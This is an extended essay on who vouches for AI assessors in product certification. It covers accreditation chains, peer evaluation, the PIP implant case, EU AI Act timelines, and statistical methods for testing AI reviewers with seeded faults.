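In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without first establishing which kind was right, by comparing thermometers of the same kind while varying details that ought not to matter. Mercury thermometers made of different sorts of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This gave a good reason to drop mercury as the standard at those temperatures, although it did not prove the air thermometer right. Certifiers can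 test an AI assessor in the same way by changing the wording or layout of a file without changing the design. The assessor fails if its verdict changes, but passing does not prove its verdict correct.

Claude Pouillet had already measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple, and several alcohol thermometers. Each was open to doubt at such low temperatures, but they all gave about −40°C. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the first.

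This seems to support coherentism, but coherentists still need to explain why agreement should count as evidence. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, by a staff member of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, suggests a reason. When very different instruments agree, the most likely explanation is that a single real property is affecting them all. The evidence is stronger the more the instruments differ in design and the wider the range over which they agree. An air thermometer and a pair of metals have little in common except the cold they are both measuring. Two language models trained on much the same text have much more in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the controller.

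Thermometry differs from certification in other ways too. Anyone could easily repeat a measurement, and water froze whatever the experimenters believed. The work took more than a century, and each provisional standard was justified afterwards by the corrections it made possible. A certificate must be justified on the day the certifier issues it. The comparison supports letting a certifier rely on an AI assessor a little more each year, provided it keeps an independent check running long enough to discover the assessor's mistakes.

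### Why distant links matter less

The infinitist has had the weakest case so far, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) strengthen it in *Fading Foundations* by treating reasons as probabilistic, as they usually are. A reliable assessor's approval makes it more likely that a design is sound but doesn't guarantee it, and a design can be sound even if its assessor is unreliable. When support is partial in this way, links matter less the further up the chain they are.

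An invented example shows how. Suppose a design that an AI assessor has passed is sound with probability 0.99 if the assessor is reliable, and with probability 0.90 if it is not. Write *r* for the probability that the assessor is reliable. The probability that the design is sound is then

0.99*r* + 0.90(1 − *r*) = 0.90 + 0.09*r*.

If the certifier knows nothing about the assessor, *r* could be anything from 0 to 1, and the answer is between 0.90 and 0.99.

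Suppose a higher assessor vouches for this one, and the lower assessor is reliable with probability 0.95 if the higher one is reliable and 0.50 if it is not. Even if we know nothing about the higher assessor, *r* must lie between 0.50 and 0.95, so the probability that the design is sound lies between 0.945 and 0.986. Adding a third assessor, with the same two probabilities, narrows the range again.

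| Links in the chain | Lowest probability that the design is sound | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| No last link | 0.982 | 0.982 |

Each new link multiplies the remaining uncertainty by 0.45, the difference between the probability that an assessor is reliable when the one above it is (0.95) and when the one above it is not (0.50). In an endless chain the uncertainty vanishes, and the design is sound with probability 0.982 although nobody vouched for the top. This contradicts the old picture of a building that stands only if its foundation does. That picture fits one special case, in which a lower assessor is certain to be reliable if the higher one is and certain to be unreliable if not. The difference is then 1, so the uncertainty does not shrink.

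The regress returns because the numbers in the chain also need justification. Estimating the 0.50 properly would require cases in which the higher assessor was known to be bad, and a count of how often the lower one was good anyway. If the right figure is 0.10, the chain still settles, but more slowly and at 0.960, so the share of faulty designs more than doubles, from 1.8% to 4%. If the 0.50 is correct but designs that pass a bad assessor are sound only 60% of the time rather than 90%, the chain settles at about 0.955. A chain converges just as smoothly with wrong numbers as with right ones, so convergence is no evidence that the numbers are right.

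The arithmetic also shows how little the checkers contribute. Of the final 0.982, 0.90 would remain even if every assessor in the chain were useless, because it reflects how often the AI designer gets things right. The certifier can learn that rate only by having someone examine or run a sample of the designer's work. Fading foundations therefore explains how a chain without a last link can support a conclusion, provided each link comes with reliable figures from outside the chain.

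### Guards who watch one another

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) took up a political version of the regress. The Roman poet Juvenal had asked who would guard the guards, and Hurwicz noted that the question suggests an infinite series of guards. He thought Juvenal too pessimistic, and gave several ways in which real societies avoid the series. Some rules need no guards because a device enforces them, like the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest by temperament. Voters can dismiss a corrupt supervisor, which gives the next one a selfish reason to behave.

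He also described a closed loop of three guards. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Hurwicz said the loop works if being watched makes each guard behave truthfully. Accreditation bodies that evaluate one another depend on something like this.

His argument depends mostly on that condition. Juvenal's guards know what they ought to do, and the danger is that they will take a bribe. Rewards and punishments can fix that, but they cannot help a circle of guards see a thief who is invisible to all of them. Similarly, an AI assessor that misses a timing fault usually does so because it cannot detect the fault, and incentives would not change that.

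Hurwicz's argument does apply to the people around the AI assessor. A vendor gains by publishing a flattering miss rate, and a certifier paid by the manufacturer gains by not checking too closely what its tool has cleared. One of his examples is an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors. Higher officials ended the arrangement with a sting operation, which also advanced their careers. An accreditation body could test a certifier in much the same way by secretly adding a design with a known fault to its queue.

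## Where do today's chains of certification end?

Accreditation bodies rely mainly on announced visits rather than undercover checks. They read a certifier's files, interview its staff and watch its assessors work. Accreditation bodies are in turn assessed by other accreditation bodies in much the same way.

### From one certificate to a ring of accreditors

Suppose a British certifier issues a certificate for the pump controller. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) has examined the certifier and attests that it meets ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products. UKAS itself works to ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Accreditation bodies from other countries examine UKAS, and there is no higher accreditor that does so. UKAS describes this peer evaluation as the basis of mutual recognition between countries. According to EA, the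 association of European accreditors, mutual recognition means that importers need not have a product tested and certified again in each country.

IAF and ILAC's *IAF/ILAC Multilateral Mutual Recognition Arrangements (Arrangements)* (2025) sets out how accreditation bodies evaluate one another. IAF and ILAC were the world associations of accreditation bodies, the first for certification and the second mainly for laboratories and inspection. The body under evaluation writes a self-assessment and sends its documents three months ahead. The evaluators come from several other accreditation bodies, and none may have worked for the body in the previous three years. They spend about a week at its offices and sample files for every type of certifier or laboratory it accredits. They also watch its assessors examine a certifier, which accreditors call witnessing. The body then responds to their findings,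 a separate group reviews the report, and a committee decides. Approval normally lasts four years, and most of the next evaluation team must be new. The committee can suspend a body for up to six months or withdraw its recognition.

These evaluators know the work well, and as foreigners they have little to fear from the body's own government. But when they look at how an accreditor handles certifiers, they normally watch only the part of the assessment done in the certifier's office. There, the evaluator watches the accreditor's assessor check whether the certifier followed the right procedure in judging a pump controller, and the evaluator and assessor may never see that controller running.

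The body under evaluation also supplies the list of assessments from which the team chooses what to watch, although the team leader sets the criteria. The reports are confidential unless the body asks to show one to particular parties. Because every member has to lend evaluators, each evaluator's employer will eventually be evaluated too. Hurwicz's three guards had a similar arrangement. Expecting the same scrutiny may make evaluators either careful or lenient, and outsiders who cannot read the reports have little way of telling which.

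Accreditation bodies also belong to regional groups, and evaluators from other regions examine those groups. The chain therefore ends in a circle, with members of the same community of accreditors evaluating one another. IAF's *Peer Evaluation Activities* lists the European group's next evaluation for July 2026.

### A new organisation at the top

IAF and ILAC stopped operating on 1 January 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both. They had agreed in 2019 to form a single organisation, according to NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter from Global ACI to regulators that the Australian accreditor published. Existing certificates stayed recognised throughout, and accreditors expect to keep using the old IAF and ILAC marks until about 1 January 2029. The old evaluation rules also remained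 in use, and APAC (2026), the Asia-Pacific group, still cited them in its own procedure in April 2026.

The change was more contentious than the letter suggests. *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents*, from Germany's accreditation body DAkkS, reports that before the launch, all 41 accreditors that took part in a resolution of the European association demanded changes to the new organisation's statutes. The association said it would otherwise decide whether to withdraw. DAkkS declared its intention to join in December 2025. It attended the April 2026 meeting in Prague only as an observer, because the statutes still had to change and the federal economics ministry would make the final decision.

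DAkkS (2026) also explains that membership leads to mutual recognition only if a state refers to Global ACI's arrangement in its law, or if the parties to a voluntary scheme agree to it by contract. Peer evaluation may therefore give a certificate credibility abroad, but it needs a law or a contract to have legal effect.

### The European version

EU law gives governments a formal role in accreditation. Under Regulation 765/2008, each member state names a single national accreditation body, which must operate not for profit and may not compete with the others. The state monitors its accreditor, and accreditors in the European association evaluate one another. If an accreditor passes this peer evaluation, authorities in other member states must accept its work as equivalent to their own accreditor's.

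For notified bodies, the chain also runs through the notifying authority that designates them, which must inform the European Commission and the other member states. Under the AI Act, they have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. EU lawmakers thus treat accreditation as a reason for less scrutiny by others.

The AI Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but its certification requirements take effect later. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that an amendment moved the requirements for one list of high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. In October 2026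 BSI, the British certifier, launched a pilot assessment of biometric systems while still working toward designation as a notified body. Until BSI is designated, the service can prepare manufacturers for certification but cannot issue certificates.

Notified bodies will assess few of the systems on the first list. Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or credit scoring carry out their own conformity assessment, and some providers of biometric systems may also do so if they follow the official standards. In those cases the chain ends with the provider, whom market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards.

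### Units and browsers

When an engineer blocks the pump's outlet, she has to trust the pressure gauge. A calibration laboratory has compared that gauge with a better one, and a chain of further comparisons leads to a national measurement institute such as Germany's PTB or America's NIST. Metrologists call a measurement traceable if every comparison in the chain is on record, together with the uncertainty it adds. The chain ends in a definition, which nobody can discover to be wrong because it is true by agreement. Since 2019 scientists have defined all the basic units through fixed values of constants. A metre, for example, is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

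Each institute still has to turn the definition into an actual length or mass with its own equipment, and may do it badly. The institutes therefore measure the same objects and publish how far their results differ. In the first such comparison after the new definition of the kilogram, the results differed by more than the institutes' stated uncertainties implied they should. The institutes settled on a consensus value, which they have used since 2021 and mean to keep until their results agree better. So even here people had to settle the remaining difference by agreement, but they based that agreement on measurements of real objects.

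The measurement system and the accreditation system also depend on each other. Accreditors vouch for the calibration laboratories in the middle of the chain, and *Global ACI*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists the bureau's formal ties with the accreditors' organisations. An AI assessor has no equivalent of the metre to refer to, because no constant of nature defines a serious fault in a controller. Several certifiers could still give their AI assessors the same controllers and compare the results.

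On the web, chains of certification end in a list of certificates that browsers trust. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that checks whether the applicant controls the site's address. The browser checks the authority's signature using a higher certificate, and so on up to a root certificate, which is signed with its own key. The browser accepts a root because Mozilla, Google, Apple or Microsoft has put it on a list of trusted roots. These companies require the authorities to undergo regular audits, but they decide for themselves which authorities to list.

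In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days of learning of the attack, and the company went bankrupt that September. In 2024 Google likewise announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust because of its repeated compliance failures.

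Browser makers, unlike product regulators, also have a way to discover bad certificates. Since 2018 Chrome has required authorities to enter new certificates in public logs. A site's owner knows which certificates she requested, so she can search the logs for any she didn't. A hospital that buys a pump has no comparable knowledge, so publishing the controller's certificate would not help it see that the controller is faulty.

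### What an ending can guarantee

The chains described so far end at a public authority, at mutual evaluation or at a definition. Most are also backed by liability, which means a court can make someone pay.

| Ending | Who or what comes last | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority | A ministry or notifying authority | Somebody has the legal power to inspect, refuse and withdraw | That its staff can recognise a weak certifier |
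| Mutual evaluation | Other accreditation bodies | Members follow similar procedures and know one another's work | That they will notice a fault they all overlook |
| Definition | A unit fixed by agreement | Everybody means the same thing by a kilogram | That a given laboratory measures it correctly |
| Liability | A court, often with an insurer behind the defendant | A reason to take care, and some chance of compensation | That anybody finds the fault before it does harm |

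Browser makers are private companies with a kind of public authority, and their power to revoke trust is stronger than that of many regulators. Of these endpoints, only a definition with laboratory comparisons comes close to an anchor, because the laboratories keep testing real objects. The other chains end with people who have power, reputation or money at stake. They have good reasons to choose reliable assessors, but those reasons don't help them identify which assessors are reliable.

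### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to some 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide. The approved design used medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel of its own. The chain of certification was formally complete, since the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system and a German public authority had designated TÜV Rheinland.

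Between November 1998 and January 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's employees hid the evidence of unapproved gel before the auditors arrived. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures, inspectors from the French regulator found the gel at the factory.

A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013. The company had gone bankrupt, so patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the switch. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps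 once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for damages to national law.

National courts struggled with the question for years. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017. In 2020, ruling on a health insurer's claim, it held that a notified body can owe damages to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, and the Court of Cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal then found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the inspectors' discovery.

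The EU's current medical device regulation requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of what they are producing. This moves the end of the chain of certification closer to the product.

An AI assessor that read only PIP's technical file would have found the approved gel described there. If it also had the invoices, it might have compared purchases of that gel with sales of implants faster than any auditor. But the company decided what its auditors saw and was willing to hide things, so even a better reader of documents could not have replaced a surprise visit to the storeroom.

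### What accreditors now require of AI

Accreditors have so far fitted AI into their existing rules. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a June 2025 UKAS bulletin, reminds certifiers that they must tell UKAS when they adopt AI. They should validate a tool before use, and again after any change that affects that validation. They should also record its outputs so that they can spot trends, and withdraw it if the results look questionable. If a tool has gone wrong, they should work out which earlier assessments it affected and recall them where necessary. They should also publish how they use, validate and monitor their AI tools.

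These are roughly the duties a laboratory has towards its instruments. A first answer to who vouches for the AI assessor is therefore the certifier that uses it. UKAS wants validation to be "as extensive as necessary" for the application, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable miss rate or a minimum number of test cases, or explain where a certifier should get designs with known faults.

Two of the safeguards also work much better for false alarms than for misses. A clean report on a faulty controller doesn't look questionable, so nobody withdraws the tool that produced it. UKAS also wants clients to be able to complain about outputs they believe are wrong, but while a manufacturer will complain if the AI assessor rejects its sound controller, it has no reason to if a faulty one passes.

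The duty to revalidate after changes will be difficult for certifiers that use another company's model. UKAS expects them to ensure that an outside provider meets the same requirements, but a small certifier has little leverage over a large AI developer that updates its models on its own schedule.

In March 2026 the accreditors UKAS and DAkkS issued a joint bulletin, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*. It adds no requirements but is more specific about what a certifier has to report. The notification should cover what the AI system does, what data its developers trained it on, where in the assessment the certifier uses it, and how far the certifier relies on it, from administrative help to delegation.

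The accreditors use translation to show that the same tool can fall into different degrees. Translating an administrative email has no effect on a certificate, but translating technical documentation for an assessor can, because a mistranslated pressure limit could change the verdict. Tools that support decisions need validation and competent users, and the certifier has to guard against automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output. Certifiers may not delegate the final decision to AI at all "under current accreditation frameworks", a prohibition that DAkkS highlights in its own summary.

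The ban protects less than it appears to because UKAS and DAkkS apply it to review and decision but not to determination, the step that AI assessors fit most naturally. If a qualified engineer reads an AI assessor's clean report, finds the file complete and signs, the certifier has not delegated the decision, but the approval still depends on the report. The accreditors' remedies are validation, trained staff and cross-checks against established procedures. If the cross-checks are limited, the certifier again relies on validation.

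### The 2026 standards

ISO and IEC also revised two standards that accreditors use. According to EA, they published ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies, on 31 March 2026 and ISO/IEC 17024, for bodies that certify people such as welders, on 1 April.

The second, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026), goes further on AI. It has a new clause on using AI in certification, and permits AI to supervise examinations provided it meets the standard's requirements. ISO (2026) summarises the duties as monitoring and validating what the AI produces, keeping appropriate human oversight and ensuring that staff are competent with the tools. According to ANSI, the draft also called for subject-matter experts to validate the outcomes. IAS (2026), an American accreditor, reports that Global ACI has set a 36-month transition to the new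 edition, so some certifiers may work without the AI clause until 2029.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the best account of how AI fits in for inspection bodies, but it covers the draft. The drafters treated AI like any other equipment. An inspection body would have to show that the AI suits the task, validate it, and define which AI-generated data it accepts as evidence. According to EA, the published edition has new provisions on controlling data and information.

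The pump controller's certifier works under ISO/IEC 17065, so neither standard governs it. The draft standard on certification schemes may matter more to this certifier. According to Anastasopoulos, the draft treats the people who design, deploy or operate an AI tool as indirectly performing conformity assessment when the tool carries out an assessment by itself. This would stop a certifier or vendor from blaming the algorithm for a missed fault, but it leaves open who checks the vendor before anything goes wrong.

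Anastasopoulos, who works for the accreditation body PJLA, concludes that AI in conformity assessment is already governed. He is right that certifiers cannot claim that no rules cover their use of AI. Technology-neutral rules also do not go out of date with each new model. But a general duty to validate only helps if somebody can tell a good validation from a poor one.

### Who can judge the AI assessor?

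Since the certifier validates its own AI assessor, the accreditor has to judge the validation. If the accreditor's representative reads in the certifier's report that the tool found 57 of 60 known faults, she needs to ask who planted the faults, whether the tool's developer had seen them during training, and whether they resemble the mistakes that today's AI designers make. A specialist in testing AI systems would ask these questions routinely, but the representative is more likely to be an expert on pumps or management systems.

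The peer evaluation rules would not require the accreditor to send someone else. Evaluators must check that an accreditor matches its assessors' expertise to the certifier's scope. Here the scope is pumps, and the AI assessor is only a resource the certifier uses, so an expert on pumps satisfies the rule. IAF and ILAC revised these rules in September 2025, three months after the first UKAS bulletin. The revised rules do not list knowledge of AI among the competences peer evaluators need, and their minimum list of risks to consider when planning an evaluation does not include a body's use of AI.

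The AI Act does better in one respect, because it requires notifying authorities to have staff with expertise in fields such as information technology and AI. Their job is to judge certifiers of AI products, but they could also examine a certifier's own tools. The act places no equivalent requirement on authorities for pumps, aircraft parts or medical devices.

Accreditors could hire outside experts, as UKAS already allows certifiers to do. But many of the people who best understand AI assessment tools work for the companies that build them, which is a problem for bodies that depend on being impartial. Accreditors may also use AI themselves. UKAS wrote its principles to support its own assessment work as well as certifiers' use of AI, so one AI tool could help judge the validation of another.

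Laboratory proficiency testing is a more promising model. An organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers. Accreditation bodies accredit these organisers too. An accreditor can see that a laboratory got a wrong answer without understanding its instrument. If organisers sent certifiers the same set of faulty and sound controllers, an accreditor without any AI specialists could compare how many faults each certifier missed. The accreditor would then depend on the organiser to choose faults like the ones AI designers make.

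## How can an AI assessor be tested with seeded faults?

To test certifiers with a set of faulty and sound controllers, an organiser first needs the faulty ones. Recalls and accident reports supply a few, but those reports may be in an AI assessor's training data. Testers therefore usually plant faults on purpose. They know where each seeded fault is, so they can count how many the assessor misses. Reactor inspectors, airport screeners and laboratories faced such tests long before AI, and researchers now use them on AI reviewers of code and scientific papers.

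### The procedure

Suppose the pump controller's certifier wants to know how often its AI assessor would pass a faulty controller.

1. List the kinds of fault that matter, such as a missing response to a blocked outlet, a wrong unit of pressure, or a requirement that the code never carries out. Decide how many of each to plant.
2. Start from controllers that have passed thorough laboratory tests and plant one fault in each copy. Run the altered copy to confirm that it misbehaves.
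3. Mix the altered controllers with untouched ones, and remove any file names, dates and comments that give the answer away. Keep the answer key from the assessor's developer and from the staff who run the test.
4. Run the AI assessor as in a real review, with the same model version, the same instructions and the same amount of paperwork.
5. Count a miss for each altered controller on which the assessor didn't report the planted fault, and a false alarm for each untouched controller that it rejected.
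6. Work out the two rates and how far chance could have moved them.

Planting genuine faults is difficult. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers. A program picked out suitable passages, and a language model rewrote some of them and explained why each new version was wrong. Further checks removed edits that broke the file or looked like typos. The researchers then examined 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 to be real, 2 not to be errors, and 5 to be ambiguous. A perfect reviewer would not report the 2 and so would appear to miss 5% of the errors. A test with planted errors of this quality therefore cannot show that an assessor's miss rate is 1%.

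Scoring can also go wrong when an assessor rejects a faulty design for the wrong reason. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted faults in the evidence behind research claims, and one AI judge objected to a mismatch between 10.9 and 11.0 when the planted mismatch was between 29.8 and 30.8. Under the step above, this counts as a miss because an engineer who investigates the reported fault and finds nothing wrong may well clear the design.

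An AI assessor's miss rate can depend heavily on whether it has to identify the fault or only reject the design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 AI models whether modules of hardware code, which engineers use to make chips, met their specifications. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty modules faulty but identified the defect in only 41%. Its miss rate is therefore 26% if only the verdict counts and 59% if the reason has to be right.

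### What a count of misses can support

If the certifier plants 200 faults and the AI assessor misses 10, the estimated miss rate is 5%. Another 200 faults would probably have given a slightly different count, so statisticians add a 95% interval, which here runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. If the true miss rate were 2.4%, the assessor would miss 10 or more of the 200 faults only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 9.0%, the assessor would miss 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. In the earlier example of 100 faulty controllers a year, between two and nine would get through.

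| Faults planted | Faults missed | Estimated miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 1.0% to 13.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

A certifier whose tool finds 57 of 60 known faults has shown that the tool misses between one fault in a hundred and one in seven.

An assessor that finds all 300 planted faults may still miss about 1% of faults. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability of finding all 300 is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *m* is about 1%. When an assessor misses none, dividing 3 by the number of planted faults gives an approximate upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of at most one miss in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 planted faults and no misses.

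Splitting the results by type of fault weakens them further. If the 200 faults fall evenly into ten types, each type has 20, and an assessor that finds all 20 could still miss 14% of other faults of that type.

The formulas also assume that each fault is an independent trial, but ten faults in one controller may all be easy to find because its code is unusually clear. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers. Because errors in the same paper may be similarly easy to find, they repeatedly drew random sets of whole papers from their results and measured how much the detection rate varied. The certifier could do the same with controllers.

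The same arithmetic applies to the false alarm rate, which is measured on the untouched controllers. An assessor that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test that includes only faulty designs, because such a test cannot measure false alarms.

### Estimating the faults nobody planted

Seeded faults can also help estimate how many real faults a particular design still contains. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the method in the early 1970s. Suppose engineers plant 50 faults in a program, and reviewers then find 40 of them, along with 20 real faults. If the reviewers found the same share of real faults as planted ones, 80%, the program had 20 / 0.8 = 25 real faults, and 5 remain.

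Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked. The Rome Air Development Center (1977), a US Air Force laboratory, issued a report on such "seeding/tagging" estimates for software.

The method assumes that planted and native faults are equally easy to find. If native faults are only half as likely to be found, the reviewers found 40% of them, so there were 50 in total and 30 remain. The counts are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the assumption holds. Even if it does, the 95% interval for finding 40 of the 50 planted faults runs from 66% to 90%, which puts the total number of native faults between 22 and 30, before allowing for chance in finding the native ones.

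A worse defect for a certifier is that the formula estimates zero native faults whenever the AI assessor finds none, whether the assessor found 49 of the planted faults or only one. The certifier would like to clear the design in this case, but only the share of planted faults found is informative.

### Steel, luggage and laboratory samples

Engineers who inspect metal for hidden cracks, using ultrasound or X-rays, measure how the miss rate varies with crack size. Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so the engineers make test pieces with cracks of many sizes and plot the share found at each size as a probability-of-detection curve. From it they read the smallest crack that inspectors can be relied on to find, commonly defined as a 90% chance of detection shown with 95% confidence. A simple way to show this for one size is to find 29 cracks out of 29, because an inspector with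 only a 90% chance of finding each crack would do so less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

Testers could draw such a curve for an AI assessor if they graded the faults by difficulty. Zubeldia and colleagues used three grades, from subtle to blatant, and nearly every capable system found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The three best systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. But these grades are comparable only within one type of error, whereas crack length can be measured in millimetres in any steel.

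Nuclear engineers learned the value of such trials after relying on expert opinion. In the 1970s a British study group chaired by Walter Marshall estimated that a reactor's pressure vessel would fail less than once in ten million years of operation. The estimate depended on experts' opinions of what ultrasonic inspection could find, which were too optimistic. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC) sent the same flawed steel pieces to teams in many countries and compared their findings with the true flaws. The trials showed that inspections under older editions of the American engineering code were not effective enough in several situations.

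Industry and regulators responded with performance demonstration. Before a team may inspect a reactor, its procedure, equipment and staff have to pass a blind test on pieces with known flaws, and too many false calls can fail the team. In a trial sponsored by the NRC, seven field teams searched for implanted cracks. They did best on carbon steel with a stainless lining, worse on wrought stainless steel and worst on cast stainless steel, and their estimates of crack depth had little relation to the real depths. In a later trial on welds between different metals, the teams' results again varied widely, which the NRC took as support for performance demonstration. A certifier should expect AI assessors' results to vary too, and not assume that a tool with a low miss rate on pump controllers will do as well on infusion pumps.

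Airports test their screeners during ordinary work. Software in the X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. If the screener marks the bag, the machine shows that the threat was artificial, and otherwise it records a miss. Real bombs are too rare for an airport to measure a miss rate from them.

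A certifier could slip altered controllers into its real queue, as accreditors might do when testing a certifier. This would test the AI assessor together with the engineers who read its reports, and show whether the engineers have begun to skim the files it found clean. The certifier would need a reliable way to withdraw the altered files before anyone signs a certificate for one.

ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisers of laboratory proficiency tests. Organisers often score results with a *z*-score, which is the laboratory's error divided by the spread the organiser considers acceptable. If a water sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, the acceptable spread is 0.5 and a laboratory reports 11.2, its score is 2.4. Organisers usually accept scores up to 2, question those between 2 and 3, and treat 3 or more as unsatisfactory.

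Certifiers would return verdicts rather than measurements, so organisers would have to count errors, and one round would reveal little. An AI assessor that misses 8% of faults has about a one in five chance of catching every fault in 20 controllers with one fault each. Organisers would have to combine results from many rounds, and start again whenever the certifier changed its model.

### Planting faults in software

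In the late 1970s, programmers began planting faults automatically with a method called mutation testing. A program makes many copies of some code and changes one small thing in each, for example turning "stop the motor if the pressure is above 8 bar" into "stop the motor if the pressure is below 8 bar". Programmers then run their tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. If a test fails, the mutant has been killed. Tests that kill 85 out of 100 mutants have a mutation score of 85%. Mutation testing was meant to grade the tests, but the same mutants can be used to grade an AI assessor.

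Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so their faults are small slips. It also assumes that tests which catch small slips will catch the larger faults they combine into. Either assumption may fail for AI designers. Another problem is that some mutants behave exactly like the original program. For example, in a loop that counts up from 0 by ones, "stop at 10" and "stop at 10 or more" do the same thing. Such mutants are not faulty, and no program can identify all of them, so people have to remove them or the assessor's miss rate will look too high.

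NIST, the American measurement institute, also hosts a public collection of test programs, the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD). By NIST's sixth exercise for testing tools, the collection held over 140,000 cases in six programming languages. Its Juliet suite contains small artificial programs with known weaknesses and corrected versions of the same code.

The Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) is a series of exercises for static analysers, which are programs that search code for faults without running it. The tools' makers run them on a set of programs, and researchers led by NIST analyse the results, as NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI* explains. The sixth round used both real bugs from public records and planted ones. NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) VI report* (2023) found that the tools' effectiveness varied greatly with the program and with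 the bug's class and complexity. The organisers also had trouble planting the bugs.

A side exercise tested two tools, Astrée and Frama-C, whose makers claim that they never miss a fault of the kinds they look for. NIST accepted the claim, but its researchers found thousands of mistakes in Juliet's list of known errors when they compared it with the tools' output. Similarly, in 6 of Mahmud's original 120 pairs of hardware modules, the "faulty" module was equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those 6 pairs accounted for half of all apparent misses. Testers should therefore have someone examine each disagreement between the assessor and the answer key before counting it as a miss.

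*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticize code. OpenAI paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Contractors then compared several criticisms of the same code without knowing who or what had written them.

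CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. But the AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer criticisms contained more of both real and nonexistent bugs. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The team also trained models to tell altered code from untouched code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that planting the bugs left no obvious traces, although larger models did better. Certifiers could run the same check on their own seeded faults.

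### What current AI reviewers miss

The largest recent test for code uses faults that people found and fixed, rather than planted ones. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced confirmed bugs to the changes that introduced them and gave AI reviewers those changes without mentioning a bug. On 1,000 changes to public projects, the best system, which used Claude Opus 5, listed the known bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9% of cases, up from a best figure of 47.7% five months earlier.

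Results were up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the change itself and reviewers more often needed to know the rest of the system. Certifiers also deal mostly with private designs. The best system cost about $3 per change, so running a test with 300 faults would cost less than $1,000. Most of the expense of a good test is therefore in finding or making the faults and confirming them.

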